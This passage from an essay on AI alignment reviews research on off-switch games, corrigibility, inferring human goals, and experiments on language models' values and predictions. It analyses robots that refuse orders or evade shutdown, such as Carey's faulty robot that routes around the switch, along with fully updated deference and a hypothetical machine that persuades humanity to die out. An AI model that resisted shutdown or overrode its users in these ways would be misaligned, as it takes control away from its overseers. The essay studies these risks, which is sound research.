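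The more irrational she is, the more the second robot eventually gains, though it gains more slowly because her orders are noisier evidence. As it learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. Such a robot would eventually refuse to fetch the smoker's cigarettes, and it would be right to refuse if its model were accurate.

The advantage can disappear if the model is wrong. Suppose the flyer tells his assistant to book the train to Lisbon, although it is slower and more expensive than flying, because he wants to cut his emissions. An assistant that assumes people care only about low prices and short trips can't find a goal that explains the order, so it treats the order as a mistake and books the flight. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked some of the features people cared about were less obedient than they should have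 been, and sometimes did worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary at first but eventually gained the full advantage. A designer who isn't sure whether people care about emissions should therefore include them in the model.

Boltzmann methods tolerate errors about how noisy people's choices are, and so does a robot that relies only on the orders it has received. A robot that also uses its prior expectations is more accurate if its model is correct, but it can give those expectations too much weight if it overestimates the noise. Milli and colleagues suggest that designers might prefer the orders-only method for this reason, even though it is theoretically inferior. But the result doesn't cover mistakes that people consistently make in one direction, such as giving in to temptation.

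Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model could have explained them. If it often couldn't, the robot keeps obeying. This improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and didn't worsen the others' results. The researchers want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to obey, but think that for now they should "err on the side of obedience."

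### When the fault is in the machine

A machine may refuse to stop even if it rates human judgement very highly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) demonstrates this with a version of the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the other half. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and counts the −50 as +54.

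The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is better for everyone, so nothing it learns about a person can change its choice. It ignores a person's order to shut down, even though it assumes that people give the best order more than 99% of the time. It correctly infers what the order implies about the person, but its formula then selects the wrong action. In 5% of games, a faulty robot meets someone who loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 per game. People can gain at most 2 from any game, so they would be better off without the robot.

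Carey then changes the program so that the robot always shuts down when someone tells it to. People can now order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys, for an average gain of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome without passing the point where the switch works, it will take that route. Giving it a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because then the working robots shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what it expects to lose works if avoiding the switch has even a slight disadvantage for the robot, but fails if avoiding it brings a slight benefit, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

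The ten-order test doesn't catch every fault either. Carey imagines a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the test, it sees people choose that action every time, as it predicted. It passes, and from then on it performs the bad action.

Carey's examples are deliberately simple, and they don't show how often real systems would contain such errors. But people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the reward function being right. Carey would rather have a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that still works if the rest of the program is faulty.

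### A machine that has learned enough

The robot has a reason to wait because it is uncertain, and that reason weakens as it learns. When its confidence rises from 70% to 99%, the benefit of waiting for a faultless human falls from 3 to 0.1. A robot that is certain has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns from the choices of people with limited judgement. That robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain what they want.

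This is the basis of an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it can about what people want, it no longer has a reason to defer to them. If it can foresee this, it may not defer even before then. It could avoid being switched off, go on learning from people and then act on what it has learned. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that this could happen if the robot has sources of information other than the human's decision.

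*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records a debate about the objection between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the true one. He also pointed out that continuing to watch is itself an action. If watching uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line, people might object, so the machine has the usual reason to ask. He added that a machine whose goal gave people 99.9% of what they could have had would probably still leave them far better off than they would be without its help.

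Yudkowsky answered that the machine doesn't have to be certain. It stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, and then acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible. He thinks that with any learning rule people currently know how to write, that average would be so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about.

They disagree mainly about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human goals that no evidence would correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports Yudkowsky here. If two explanations of the smoker fit everything she would ever do, they also give the same predictions about when she would press the off switch, so her pressing it can't help the machine choose between them. Including her true goal among the possibilities is not enough, because the machine also needs the right assumptions about her errors.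 If it assumed her errors were rare and random, each cigarette she smoked would make it more confident that she wanted to smoke. That mistaken belief might eventually lead it to dismiss her order to stop buying cigarettes as a slip.

The outcome need not be as bad as Yudkowsky expects. A machine could be wrong about cigarettes and right about nearly everything else. Yudkowsky gives no proof that the errors would be large, but Russell's 99.9% is also an assumption.

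### Keeping it willing to stop

Designers could keep the machine's uncertainty broad. In the original example, they could program it to believe the action has a 50% chance of being good even though the evidence supports 70%. It would then wait for anyone with an error rate below 50%. If people erred 40% of the time, waiting would be worth 3 and acting would be worth 4, so people would lose an average of 1 per decision. *The Off-Switch Game* finds that such losses grow faster when the machine has more actions to choose from. The protection is also temporary if the machine keeps learning, and a machine that never learned would be little use as an assistant.

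Designers could instead have the machine estimate a separate error rate for each kind of decision, so that lapses over cake wouldn't count against an order to shut down. This is clearly better than a single rate for everything, but the designers would need examples of good and bad shutdown decisions, which will be scarce for very powerful systems, and someone would have to judge which decisions were bad. Small errors in the estimate could also matter. A machine that is 99% confident that it is right defers to someone who errs 0.5% of the time but not to someone who errs 2% of the time, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that difference.

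Another approach makes deference a constraint that doesn't depend on how rational people seem. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a proposal by Nayebi that ranks the machine's objectives lexicographically. If allowing shutdown comes first, no expected benefit from a lower objective can outweigh it. The machine's deference doesn't depend on being uncertain about what people want, so learning more gives it no reason to stop deferring.

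The drawback is that the machine also obeys mistaken orders. It would stop for the toddler, or for a thief who had taken the controls, unless its designers specified whose orders count. They would also have to prevent it from avoiding the order, as Carey's faulty robot does, and ensure that a programming error didn't remove the constraint.

Designers can reduce this drawback by applying the constraint only to orders to stop. The machine could still decline to fetch the smoker's cigarettes, but it couldn't prevent her from switching it off. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes such a system as one that doesn't work against its operators when a safe shutdown procedure is ready. Preparing that procedure matters because nobody should cut the power to a car at full speed or a ventilator in use. With a safe procedure in place, stopping the machine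 by mistake usually just delays its work, while the harm from a mistaken refusal to stop may be permanent. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, a machine plans to halt climate change in a way that would permanently turn the sky orange. If people stop the machine and later decide to accept an orange sky, they can switch it back on.

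## Would it copy people's conduct, or condemn them for it?

An AI that lets people switch it off can still do harm before they do. Many people worry that an AI will pick up humanity's bad habits, while others worry that it will condemn people for them.

### The bad parent

A father tells his son never to smoke and lights a cigarette as he says it. The boy might learn that smoking is fine, whatever adults say. He might also learn that people don't have to follow the rules they recite. That lesson would be worse, because it applies to every rule his father gives him, including the ones about crossing the road.

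In the bad parent argument, AI is in the boy's position. On this view, if developers tell a system to be honest but train it on records of a world in which people often gain by deceit, it will copy what people do in the records instead of doing what it was told. Some people who accept the argument think it may be impossible to build a reliably good AI until human societies live up to their own ideals.

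The claim that the system would follow the records needs more support. People don't always copy a bad example, and a smoker's son may grow up hating cigarettes. The records also include people's reactions to conduct. In his 2023 talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, Stuart Russell described the written record of humanity as "a record of humans doing things and other people being upset about it". A system trained on that record would find the victim's anger as well as the lie. It could also learn, as fraud investigators do, that deceit sometimes benefits the deceiver, without becoming deceitful itself.

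### Learning what people want without acting as they do

Russell answered the worry about bad examples in his 2017 talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*. He argued that a robot that watched people behave badly, for instance by raiding the fridge, wouldn't have to do the same. It could work out why they did it and perhaps help them resist. He made the same point about his coffee robot in an article for the website Edge.

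A machine that copied a smoker who keeps trying to quit would also make resolutions and break them. Russell's machine would pursue her goals without copying her lapses, so his reply answers the worry that a machine would copy people's conduct. But the reply works only if the machine can tell her goals from her errors.

The machine also has to deal with people who want bad things. If someone does wrong to pay for his children's schooling, Russell expects the machine to help with the schooling without doing wrong itself. That works when the wrong is only a means. But a man who enjoys humiliating his colleagues wants the humiliation itself, and a machine that served only him would help him humiliate them. Russell wants machines to respect everyone's preferences, so the colleagues' wishes would count against his. How much weight his enjoyment deserves, if any, is a moral question that the machine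 can't answer by observing how people behave.

### Systems trained to imitate

Russell's reply fits machines built to infer goals, but developers first train language models to predict human text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts it to give a higher probability to the word a person wrote. This step doesn't require the model to separate what the writer wanted from what the writer did wrong. If smokers who write "I'm giving up on Monday" in their diaries usually report a relapse by Wednesday, a good predictor will continue such a diary with a relapse.

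Russell acknowledges this limit in *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, where he distinguishes between common and indexical goals that a system might acquire by imitation. A common goal, such as limiting climate change, satisfies everyone no matter who achieves it. An indexical goal refers to whoever has it. Someone who wants to drink coffee or rule the universe won't be satisfied if the robot does it instead. People have many indexical goals, so Russell concludes that "Imitation learning is not alignment." An imitator of the flyer might acquire his concern for the climate, which would be welcome, but it might also acquire his wish that nobody interfere with his plans and apply that to its own.

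Predicting how people behave is still different from behaving like them. A language model can continue both a swindler's letter and a sermon, and which of them its own behaviour resembles depends on the prompt and on later training, in which developers reward some kinds of answer over others. Text also gives a lopsided picture of human life, since the flyer's posts about the climate are more likely to be in the training data than records of his flights. The data may therefore contain more of people's ideals than the bad parent argument suggests, although news reports, court records and novels describe plenty of lapses.

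An AI that accurately copied ordinary people could be dangerous even though they rarely try to take over the world, because small vices matter more at scale. Suppose people mislead each other in one answer out of a hundred, and the AI that copies them answers ten million questions a day. It would give 100,000 misleading answers daily. If it misled everyone about the same subjects, asking it again wouldn't help.

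### From "people do it" to "it is right"

Some designers might want a machine to copy people because they think human behaviour shows what is acceptable. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, call this approach mimetic. A mimetic machine would be only as honest as the average person, whereas an anchored machine would follow a principle of honesty with a few recognised exceptions, such as lying to a gunman who asks where your wife is.

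They illustrate the flaw in the mimetic approach with a short argument:

- Few people tell the truth.
- Therefore, not telling the truth is ethical.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premise is only about what people do and the conclusion is about what is right. This is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

One could fill the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this allows a moral conclusion, but they reject the premise. Most people cheat a little, and machines that did the same would cause harm. People also don't want to have all the values they observe in others, so they have little reason to want machines to have them. A defender could reply that "our values" means the values people endorse, not everything their conduct displays. That premise is much better, but the machine would then have to distinguish endorsed values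 from lapses, which it can't do from behaviour alone.

Copying can work if the people being copied behave well. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. They suggest that on a crowded New York street, the same method could produce a "demon wheelchair" that jostles people. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that if machines were shown only good behaviour, their norms would come from the trainers' principles, which the trainers would have to state and justify. Asking people to vote on what is right has a similar weakness, because a majority can choose wrongly, as when Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted by 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

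Kim and colleagues favour principles that people can derive by reasoning. One such principle tests whether someone's reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. For example, a thief steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone in his position stole, shops would protect their watches better and he couldn't get away with it, so the theft fails the test. A false promise also fails, because nobody would believe promises if everyone made false ones whenever it suited them.

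The flyer might pass this test. His reasons are that he wants to see his mother and that one passenger makes almost no difference to the climate. Even if everyone with those reasons flew, one passenger would still make almost no difference. Many people would think this judgment is too lenient. An anchored machine avoids copying people's faults, but its designers still have to choose principles that others may reject.

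*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the is–ought objection to systems that infer goals. It argues that assistance games do not escape the objection, because they assume that human values take the form of a utility function, which is itself a normative commitment. That criticism is fair, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no method can infer goals from behaviour without some normative assumption. People can at least examine and dispute the assumption that an AI should help people get what they want.

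The is–ought objection gives designers a reason not to use conduct as a standard, but it doesn't predict whether a machine will copy people. Kim and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages after Twitter users sent it racist and misogynistic ones. Tay could do this by reproducing a pattern, without concluding that racism was right.

### Do language models say one thing and choose another?

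If AI systems had learned from people that stated values needn't guide conduct, one would expect them to endorse values and then choose actions that contradict them. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for this in seven language models. They combined 12 countries, 11 topics (such as work and religion) and 56 values (such as equality and social power). For each combination, they had a language model write one action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. They asked the seven models how far they agreed with each value and, separately, which of the two actions they would choose.

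The match between statements and choices was scored from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lowest, at 0.179, and GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 0.564, while random answers would score about 0.3. These scores depend heavily on the minority of values that a model rejects. The raw counts look less alarming, but chance matches are more likely when most answers are "agree".

| Model | Endorsed the value, chose against it | Rejected the value, chose in line with it | Share of 7,392 pairs in conflict |
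|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 802 | 284 | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 789 | 413 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 497 | 695 | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

The first four models mostly endorsed values and then chose against them, as we would expect if the bad parent argument were right. The other three mostly rejected values and then chose in line with them. That can look hypocritical too. In a scenario about work in India, for example, a model rejected social power, then chose to make decisions for its team and hold everyone to its deadlines. So the direction of the mismatch doesn't show whether a model has learned hypocrisy.

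Some of the conflicts are also doubtful. One model endorsed loyalty but chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, which a loyal member might well do. Reviewers with relevant cultural backgrounds rated 88% of a sample of the actions as correct, so poorly matched actions may explain part of the gap.

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared language models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in specific situations. In one example, GPT agreed that employees should be paid according to their contribution. When a colleague who contributed 5% less than others insisted on an equal bonus, GPT attributed this to a wish to maximise his pay. When the prompt put GPT in the colleague's position, it chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure.

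The probability of choosing according to a given principle shifted by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where 1 is a complete reversal. Gu and colleagues excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it usually refused to take a side on the general questions.

Not all these shifts show a model breaking its own principles. One general question was whether *people* put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the follow-up questions, the model had to choose as Peter or as Kate, and GPT preferred looks as Peter and money as Kate. That may reflect a stereotype about men and women, but GPT hadn't stated a principle of its own.

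The choices in both experiments were hypothetical, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. The models chose the shorter version more often when a task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Such questions lost 310 points on the Elo scale, which corresponds to being rejected in about 86% of pairings.

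People also avoid dull work and awkward truths, but the models didn't necessarily learn these habits from us. A model could learn to avoid awkward truths from ratings that reward pleasant answers, even if nobody in its training data avoided one. Wang and colleagues think that training objectives don't easily explain many of the preferences they found, including the models' preference for "leisure", but they didn't trace these preferences to human text. They measured only choices, so their results don't show a gap between values and actions. However, they cite Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that different models state almost the same values but often behave differently from what they state.

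None of these results shows that models learned the gap from people. Gu and colleagues expected a gap because models learn from text full of human inconsistency, but they didn't test that explanation. They argue that biased data can't fully explain the gap, and that models apply different principles in specific situations. A model's statements and choices might also diverge because developers trained it more heavily on what to say than on what to choose.

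Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same rules but different stories. In one set of stories, the characters keep the rules they profess, and in the other they break them. If the copy trained on the rule-breaking stories also broke rules that never appeared in them, it would have learned that rules needn't be kept. If it broke only the rules it had seen characters break, it would have imitated particular habits. The researchers could train a third copy on stories in which other characters condemn the rule-breakers, to see whether disapproval changes what the model learns.

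### Would it punish us?

An AI that took human ideals seriously might judge people by them instead of copying their conduct. One familiar fear is that a superintelligent machine will notice that people say they love the planet while wrecking it, decide that humanity is hypocritical or destructive, and take control or get rid of us.

Facts about human behaviour alone can't justify that decision, just as they couldn't justify grounding the flyer. The fact that people pollute doesn't imply that they ought to be restrained or that pollution is fine. The machine would also need a moral premise, for example that people who knowingly cause harm deserve to lose their freedom. To condemn the whole species, it would have to assume as well that infants and people who have never flown may be made to suffer for what others do.

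The machine would also need a motive to act on its verdict. A doctor may think a smoker brought his illness on himself and still treat him, because she cares about his health and doesn't think it is her job to punish him. A machine could likewise judge people harshly and keep helping them. It would restrain them as a punishment only if doing so served one of its goals.

Both the moral premise and the motive could come from people. Human writing contains much contempt for humanity and many stories in which the guilty get what they deserve. A system trained to imitate that writing might reproduce the contempt and, if it could act in the world, perhaps the punishment too. Chatbots' opinions of humanity are weak evidence of this. In one test, 29 of 35 replies from 12 models said that people put belonging, approval or self-justification above truth and principles, but UNIAN reports that the organisers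 don't think this proves that the models have beliefs.

Designers could also supply the moral premise by accident. If they build a machine to be honest, it has a standard that most people sometimes fail to meet. But a rule against lying needn't include a duty to stop other people from lying, and designers can limit a machine's principles to its own conduct. Kim and colleagues also include respect for autonomy among their principles, which would count against grounding the flyer even if he deserved blame.

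A machine could do just as much harm without judging anyone. In the Preposterous Universe podcast interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell imagines asking a machine to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. The simplest way is to get rid of the people whose economic activity produces it. If its instructions also forbid killing anyone, the machine could run a social media campaign for decades to persuade people that having children is immoral, until humanity died out. The campaign would condemn people for destroying the planet even if the machine believed none of it.

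This danger requires only a badly chosen goal and enough power to pursue it, so it is more plausible than a machine turning on people for their hypocrisy. Keeping our promises wouldn't protect us from it. Russell again proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want. If it didn't know whether they wanted to live, it would have a reason to ask before acting.

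## Would a more capable system read people correctly?

Many of the learners that misread people in earlier examples had very little information about human psychology. The program that mistook a procrastinator for someone who didn't care about her paper had no way to represent procrastination. Language models have far more information, because developers train them on novels about temptation, memoirs of addiction and economics textbooks that explain why people who want lower emissions don't cut their own. A chatbot given the smoker's story will very likely answer that she wants to stop and finds it hard.

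If today's models can already tell a habit from a life goal, a more capable model should do it better. This is probably the best reason to doubt premise 3, that the system does not correctly separate goals from errors.

### Judgement about as good as a person's

Matthew Barnett applied this thought to an old dispute in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He addressed Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had long warned that human values are too complex to specify. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, you wish for your mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey's order to fill a cauldron leaves out everything else he cares about.

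Barnett thinks GPT-4 showed that this problem is easier than they had suggested. It usually did what users meant rather than what they literally said, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett thinks developers could soon describe an outcome to such a model, ask whether it is good, and use the answers as a value function about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. This is a stronger claim than saying that the model understands human values, because a model could understand them and still lie or stay silent. But Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

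A reviewer of the post on LessWrong explained why the timing matters. In 2007, people in these debates assumed that a superintelligence could work out human values but expected it to kill everyone before the knowledge was any use. By 2023, a much weaker and safer system could supply a rough version of that knowledge. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect machines to handle language so well so early.

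An ordinary person's judgement may be good enough for the smoker, whom most people would understand. It is less reliable for the flyer, because many people would call him a hypocrite without asking how he votes. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and he points out that Yudkowsky wrote in his essay about capturing the judgements a person would actually make.

Ordinary people have never had to rank all the outcomes that a very powerful machine could bring about. A value function that gives slightly too much weight to patient satisfaction forms would do little harm in a choice between two clinics. But a machine using the same function to search every possible policy for the highest score might find one that involves drugging patients before they fill in the form. The harder a machine searches, the more likely it is to find policies that the function scores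 wrongly.

### Knowing without caring

The usual reply to Barnett is named after Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". On this view, the main difficulty was always making a machine pursue human values, because a machine can understand them without pursuing them. Programmers set the machine's goals while it is still weak and they understand human values imperfectly. It may later understand those values better than they do, but the goals they gave it still determine how it uses that knowledge.

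Programmers might try to avoid this by telling the early machine to adopt better goals once it is clever enough to recognise them. Bensinger answers that they would have to write that instruction into the early machine as well. If they described "better" slightly wrongly, the machine would aim at what they had described.

Barnett quotes a research agenda from the institute that points out a similar relation between people and evolution. Natural selection made sex pleasant because sex leads to reproduction. People who learn this still use contraceptives. They understand the process that gave them their desires, but they still desire the same things.

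Barnett thinks many people misread Bensinger's essay. The genie in it obeys the goal in its code too exactly and is indifferent to what the programmers meant by it. That description fits a machine with a hand-written objective, but nobody writes one for a language model. Developers train the model on examples and ratings until it behaves as they like. In a later comment, Barnett restated his main point as a claim about behaviour: language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended.

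This is evidence that models act on what users mean as well as understand it, because a model that understood users but didn't act on that understanding would fail them constantly. But the evidence comes mostly from tasks whose results people can check. A model that had learned to produce whatever its raters approve of would behave just like one that had learned to serve their interests, as long as the raters could tell good answers from bad ones. The two models would behave differently when advising on something the raters couldn't judge, such as a drug whose side effects appear after ten years. Barnett's evidence is therefore stronger against the literal-minded genie than against a machine that aims at approval.

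### What human writing adds

Barnett's claim is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that nobody can work out a person's goals from behaviour alone. Writing is behaviour, so the proof applies to it too, but human writing is full of people's judgements of one another, and a learner can use these if it assumes they are roughly right. Developers supply that assumption when they train a model to give answers people accept as true and then rely on what it tells them.

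The assumption works well for the woman who knits every evening, because hardly anyone would write that she is trying to win the Tour de France. It works less well when writers disagree, and it fails when they share a mistake. Nearly all of Huckleberry Finn's neighbours would have written that he ought to return Jim to slavery, so a model trained on their letters and newspapers might have described his refusal as weakness of will.

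Human writing helps even less with Bensinger's problem, which is about the system's motivation. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what an observer can infer about a person, so solving that inference problem would not solve Bensinger's.

A model may also have relevant knowledge and fail to apply it. Suppose a shop gives a model the smoker's purchase history and asks what to offer her next. The model could write a good essay about addiction, but we would need experiments to find out whether it takes addiction into account when it picks the offer.

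### Do models expect people to be too rational?

Early experiments suggested that language models overrate human rationality. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested five models current in spring 2024. In the first task, each model predicted which of two gambles people would choose, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The researchers compared the predictions with real choices on 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They also compared the predictions with the simple rule of taking the gamble that pays more on average.

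The results below are correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. People's own choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule.

| Model | Agreement with people's choices | Agreement with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, answering at once | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 70B, reasoning first | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering at once | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first | 0.64 | 0.93 |
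| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.61 | 0.94 |

Step-by-step reasoning brought the predictions somewhat closer to people's actual choices and much closer to the rational choices. Among the models that reasoned first, GPT-4o's predictions matched the rational choices far more closely than Llama 3 70B's did, but were no better at predicting people. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

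The models predicted people's choices poorly, but that doesn't show that they overlooked human errors. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $11 gives up 50 cents on average, but she may dislike risk rather than be making a mistake. Data can also correct the poor predictions. Liu and colleagues mention that Binz and Schulz had already trained a language model on the same collection of gambles, after which it predicted people's choices about as well as models built for the purpose.

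In the second task, a model inferred preferences from choices instead of predicting choices from preferences. It ranked 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Giving up two other sweets to get it, for example, is better evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking and 0.95 with a rational model's. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the figures fell to 0.87 and at most 0.74. In the version with sweets, people's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the rational model's, so people also assume that others choose sensibly.

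The rational model in this task assumes Boltzmann rationality, so GPT-4o and the human participants both reasoned roughly as a Boltzmann learner would. This reasoning is sensible for sweets of different colours but wrong for the doughnut eater, who gives in to temptation on most days. People who rank sweets this way still understand her easily. The task contained no hint of temptation, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o would understand her too.

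Economists have since found a similar tendency in somewhat newer models, using a game called "guess the number". Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and in a common version the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best choice about 33. If everyone reasoned that way and picked 33, the best choice would be 22, and perfectly rational players who expect the same of one another all pick 0. But if a class of students averages 36, the winning number is 24, and a player who picks 5 has overestimated how far the others would reason.

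HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that language models made this mistake whether their opponents were first-year undergraduates or experienced scientists. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. So models released in 2025 still made the mistake, at least in this game. The newest systems may do better, and a player who learns how the students did in the last round can easily adjust.

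### Past choices or written instructions?

A more recent experiment gave a model information about the person it had to predict. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 Americans to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The agent's decisions could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to take both tasks seriously. They then made 13 similar choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 had to predict from either the earlier choices or the instructions.

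| Information about the person | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| The 13 choices, with a standard economic model in place of Claude | 75% |

Choices beat instructions by only three percentage points, but the difference was too consistent to be chance. Two well-chosen earlier decisions were enough to match the instructions. When Claude put what the choices revealed into words, those words worked nearly as well as the choices themselves (third row), which suggests that the instructions did worse because of what people had written. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. People leave out what seems obvious to them. For example, a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington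 may forget to rule out a very long layover.

The gap was wider for people whose choices broke the standard rules of rational choice. For example, someone may prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so under the standard theory the preference shouldn't change. Each such pattern in a person's earlier choices lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 points, and of predictions from choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are easier to act on than to describe.

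Ellis and Huang also looked at cases where the choices and the instructions pointed to different predictions. Given both, Claude made the prediction that fit the instructions 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think the difference may come from training, because Anthropic trains Claude on explicit written principles while OpenAI relies on people's ratings, but they did not test this. The two percentages come from slightly different sets of cases, because each model's own predictions determined which cases counted as conflicts.

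Even so, two capable models disagreed about how much weight to give what people say compared with what they do, which is the question the smoker example raises. A more capable model would not necessarily weigh the two better, because it needs some standard of success to learn from, and whoever trains it has to choose that standard.

This experiment used people's later choices as the standard, which suits lotteries but would be a poor test for the smoker. Suppose she writes "I'm giving up, so don't buy me cigarettes" and then smokes on 28 of the next 30 evenings. An agent that relied on her record and predicted a cigarette every evening would score 93%. One that took her at her word would score 7%, although it might be the only one that understood what she wanted. Ellis and Huang leave such cases to future research, noting that a person's true preferences may be unclear when temptation by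 immediate rewards, or a wish to look good, makes their choices differ from what they say. Their results show how well people can convey their attitudes to risk, but don't extend to goals that are hard to see in a person's behaviour.

### When a model judges someone's reasoning

Models that learn from people how to recognise mistakes may also learn to condemn sound reasoning. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with experiments that Cao and colleagues had run on people in 2019.

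In the main experiment, the participant reads about a man and a woman who work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The participant estimates which is the pilot, then revises the estimate after learning that one has spoken to air traffic control. The participant then answers some unrelated questions and reads a different story, in which a man and a woman have both performed surgery. Person X says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. The participant rates how intelligent, accurate, fair and just this statement is, from 1 to 7.

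People and models both used the fact that most pilots are men in their own estimates, but then marked Person X down for applying the same reasoning to doctors. People's median ratings were 3 or 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Claude gave the lowest possible mark for fairness and justice in all 840 of its sessions. In a separate test with imaginary money, Claude typically gave Person X nothing and gave 15 cents to someone who said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o treated Person X and the other person almost alike.

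The models also distinguished between jobs less than people did. People objected strongly when the job was doctor but not significantly when it was construction worker, while the models condemned the equivalent remark about butchers, firefighters and construction workers too.

Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but their data suggest a partial defence of the models. Suppose a man at the hospital has a 70% chance of being a doctor and a woman has a 30% chance, and that half of doctors but only 5% of nurses have performed surgery. If both people have performed surgery, the chance of being a doctor rises to 96% for the man and 81% for the woman, so Person X is right. But when Vitali and Banaji asked the models what share of nurses perform surgery, they answered exactly 0% in at least 99% of sessions. If no nurse performs surgery, both people are certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong.

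The low marks for accuracy therefore fit what the models had said about nurses. The marks for fairness and justice are harder to defend, since on that view Person X has only made a mistake about hospitals. Vitali and Banaji had predicted that Claude would judge more harshly because Anthropic trains it on explicit moral principles. Claude was harsher, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the experiment didn't link the harshness to any part of their training.

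A model might treat the flyer the same way. If he says that staying at home would make almost no difference to the climate, he is correct, but he sounds as if he is making an excuse. A model that reacted to how the remark sounds might attribute it to selfishness or bad reasoning and miss that he would gladly vote for a carbon tax. This is conjecture, since nobody in these experiments asked about flying, and both models are now old. But a model could learn this mistake from people, and many people would not notice it.

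### Which errors does capability remove?

More capable systems should make fewer of the mistakes that later events expose. A learner that believes a closed bus route is still running, or that students will pick 5 in a guessing game, soon makes a wrong prediction and can learn from it. Broad knowledge also helps a system think of the right explanation, which the procrastinator's observer could not do. Mistaking the smoker's habit for her life's ambition is an error of this kind, and capable systems will probably make it rarely when asked directly what she wants.

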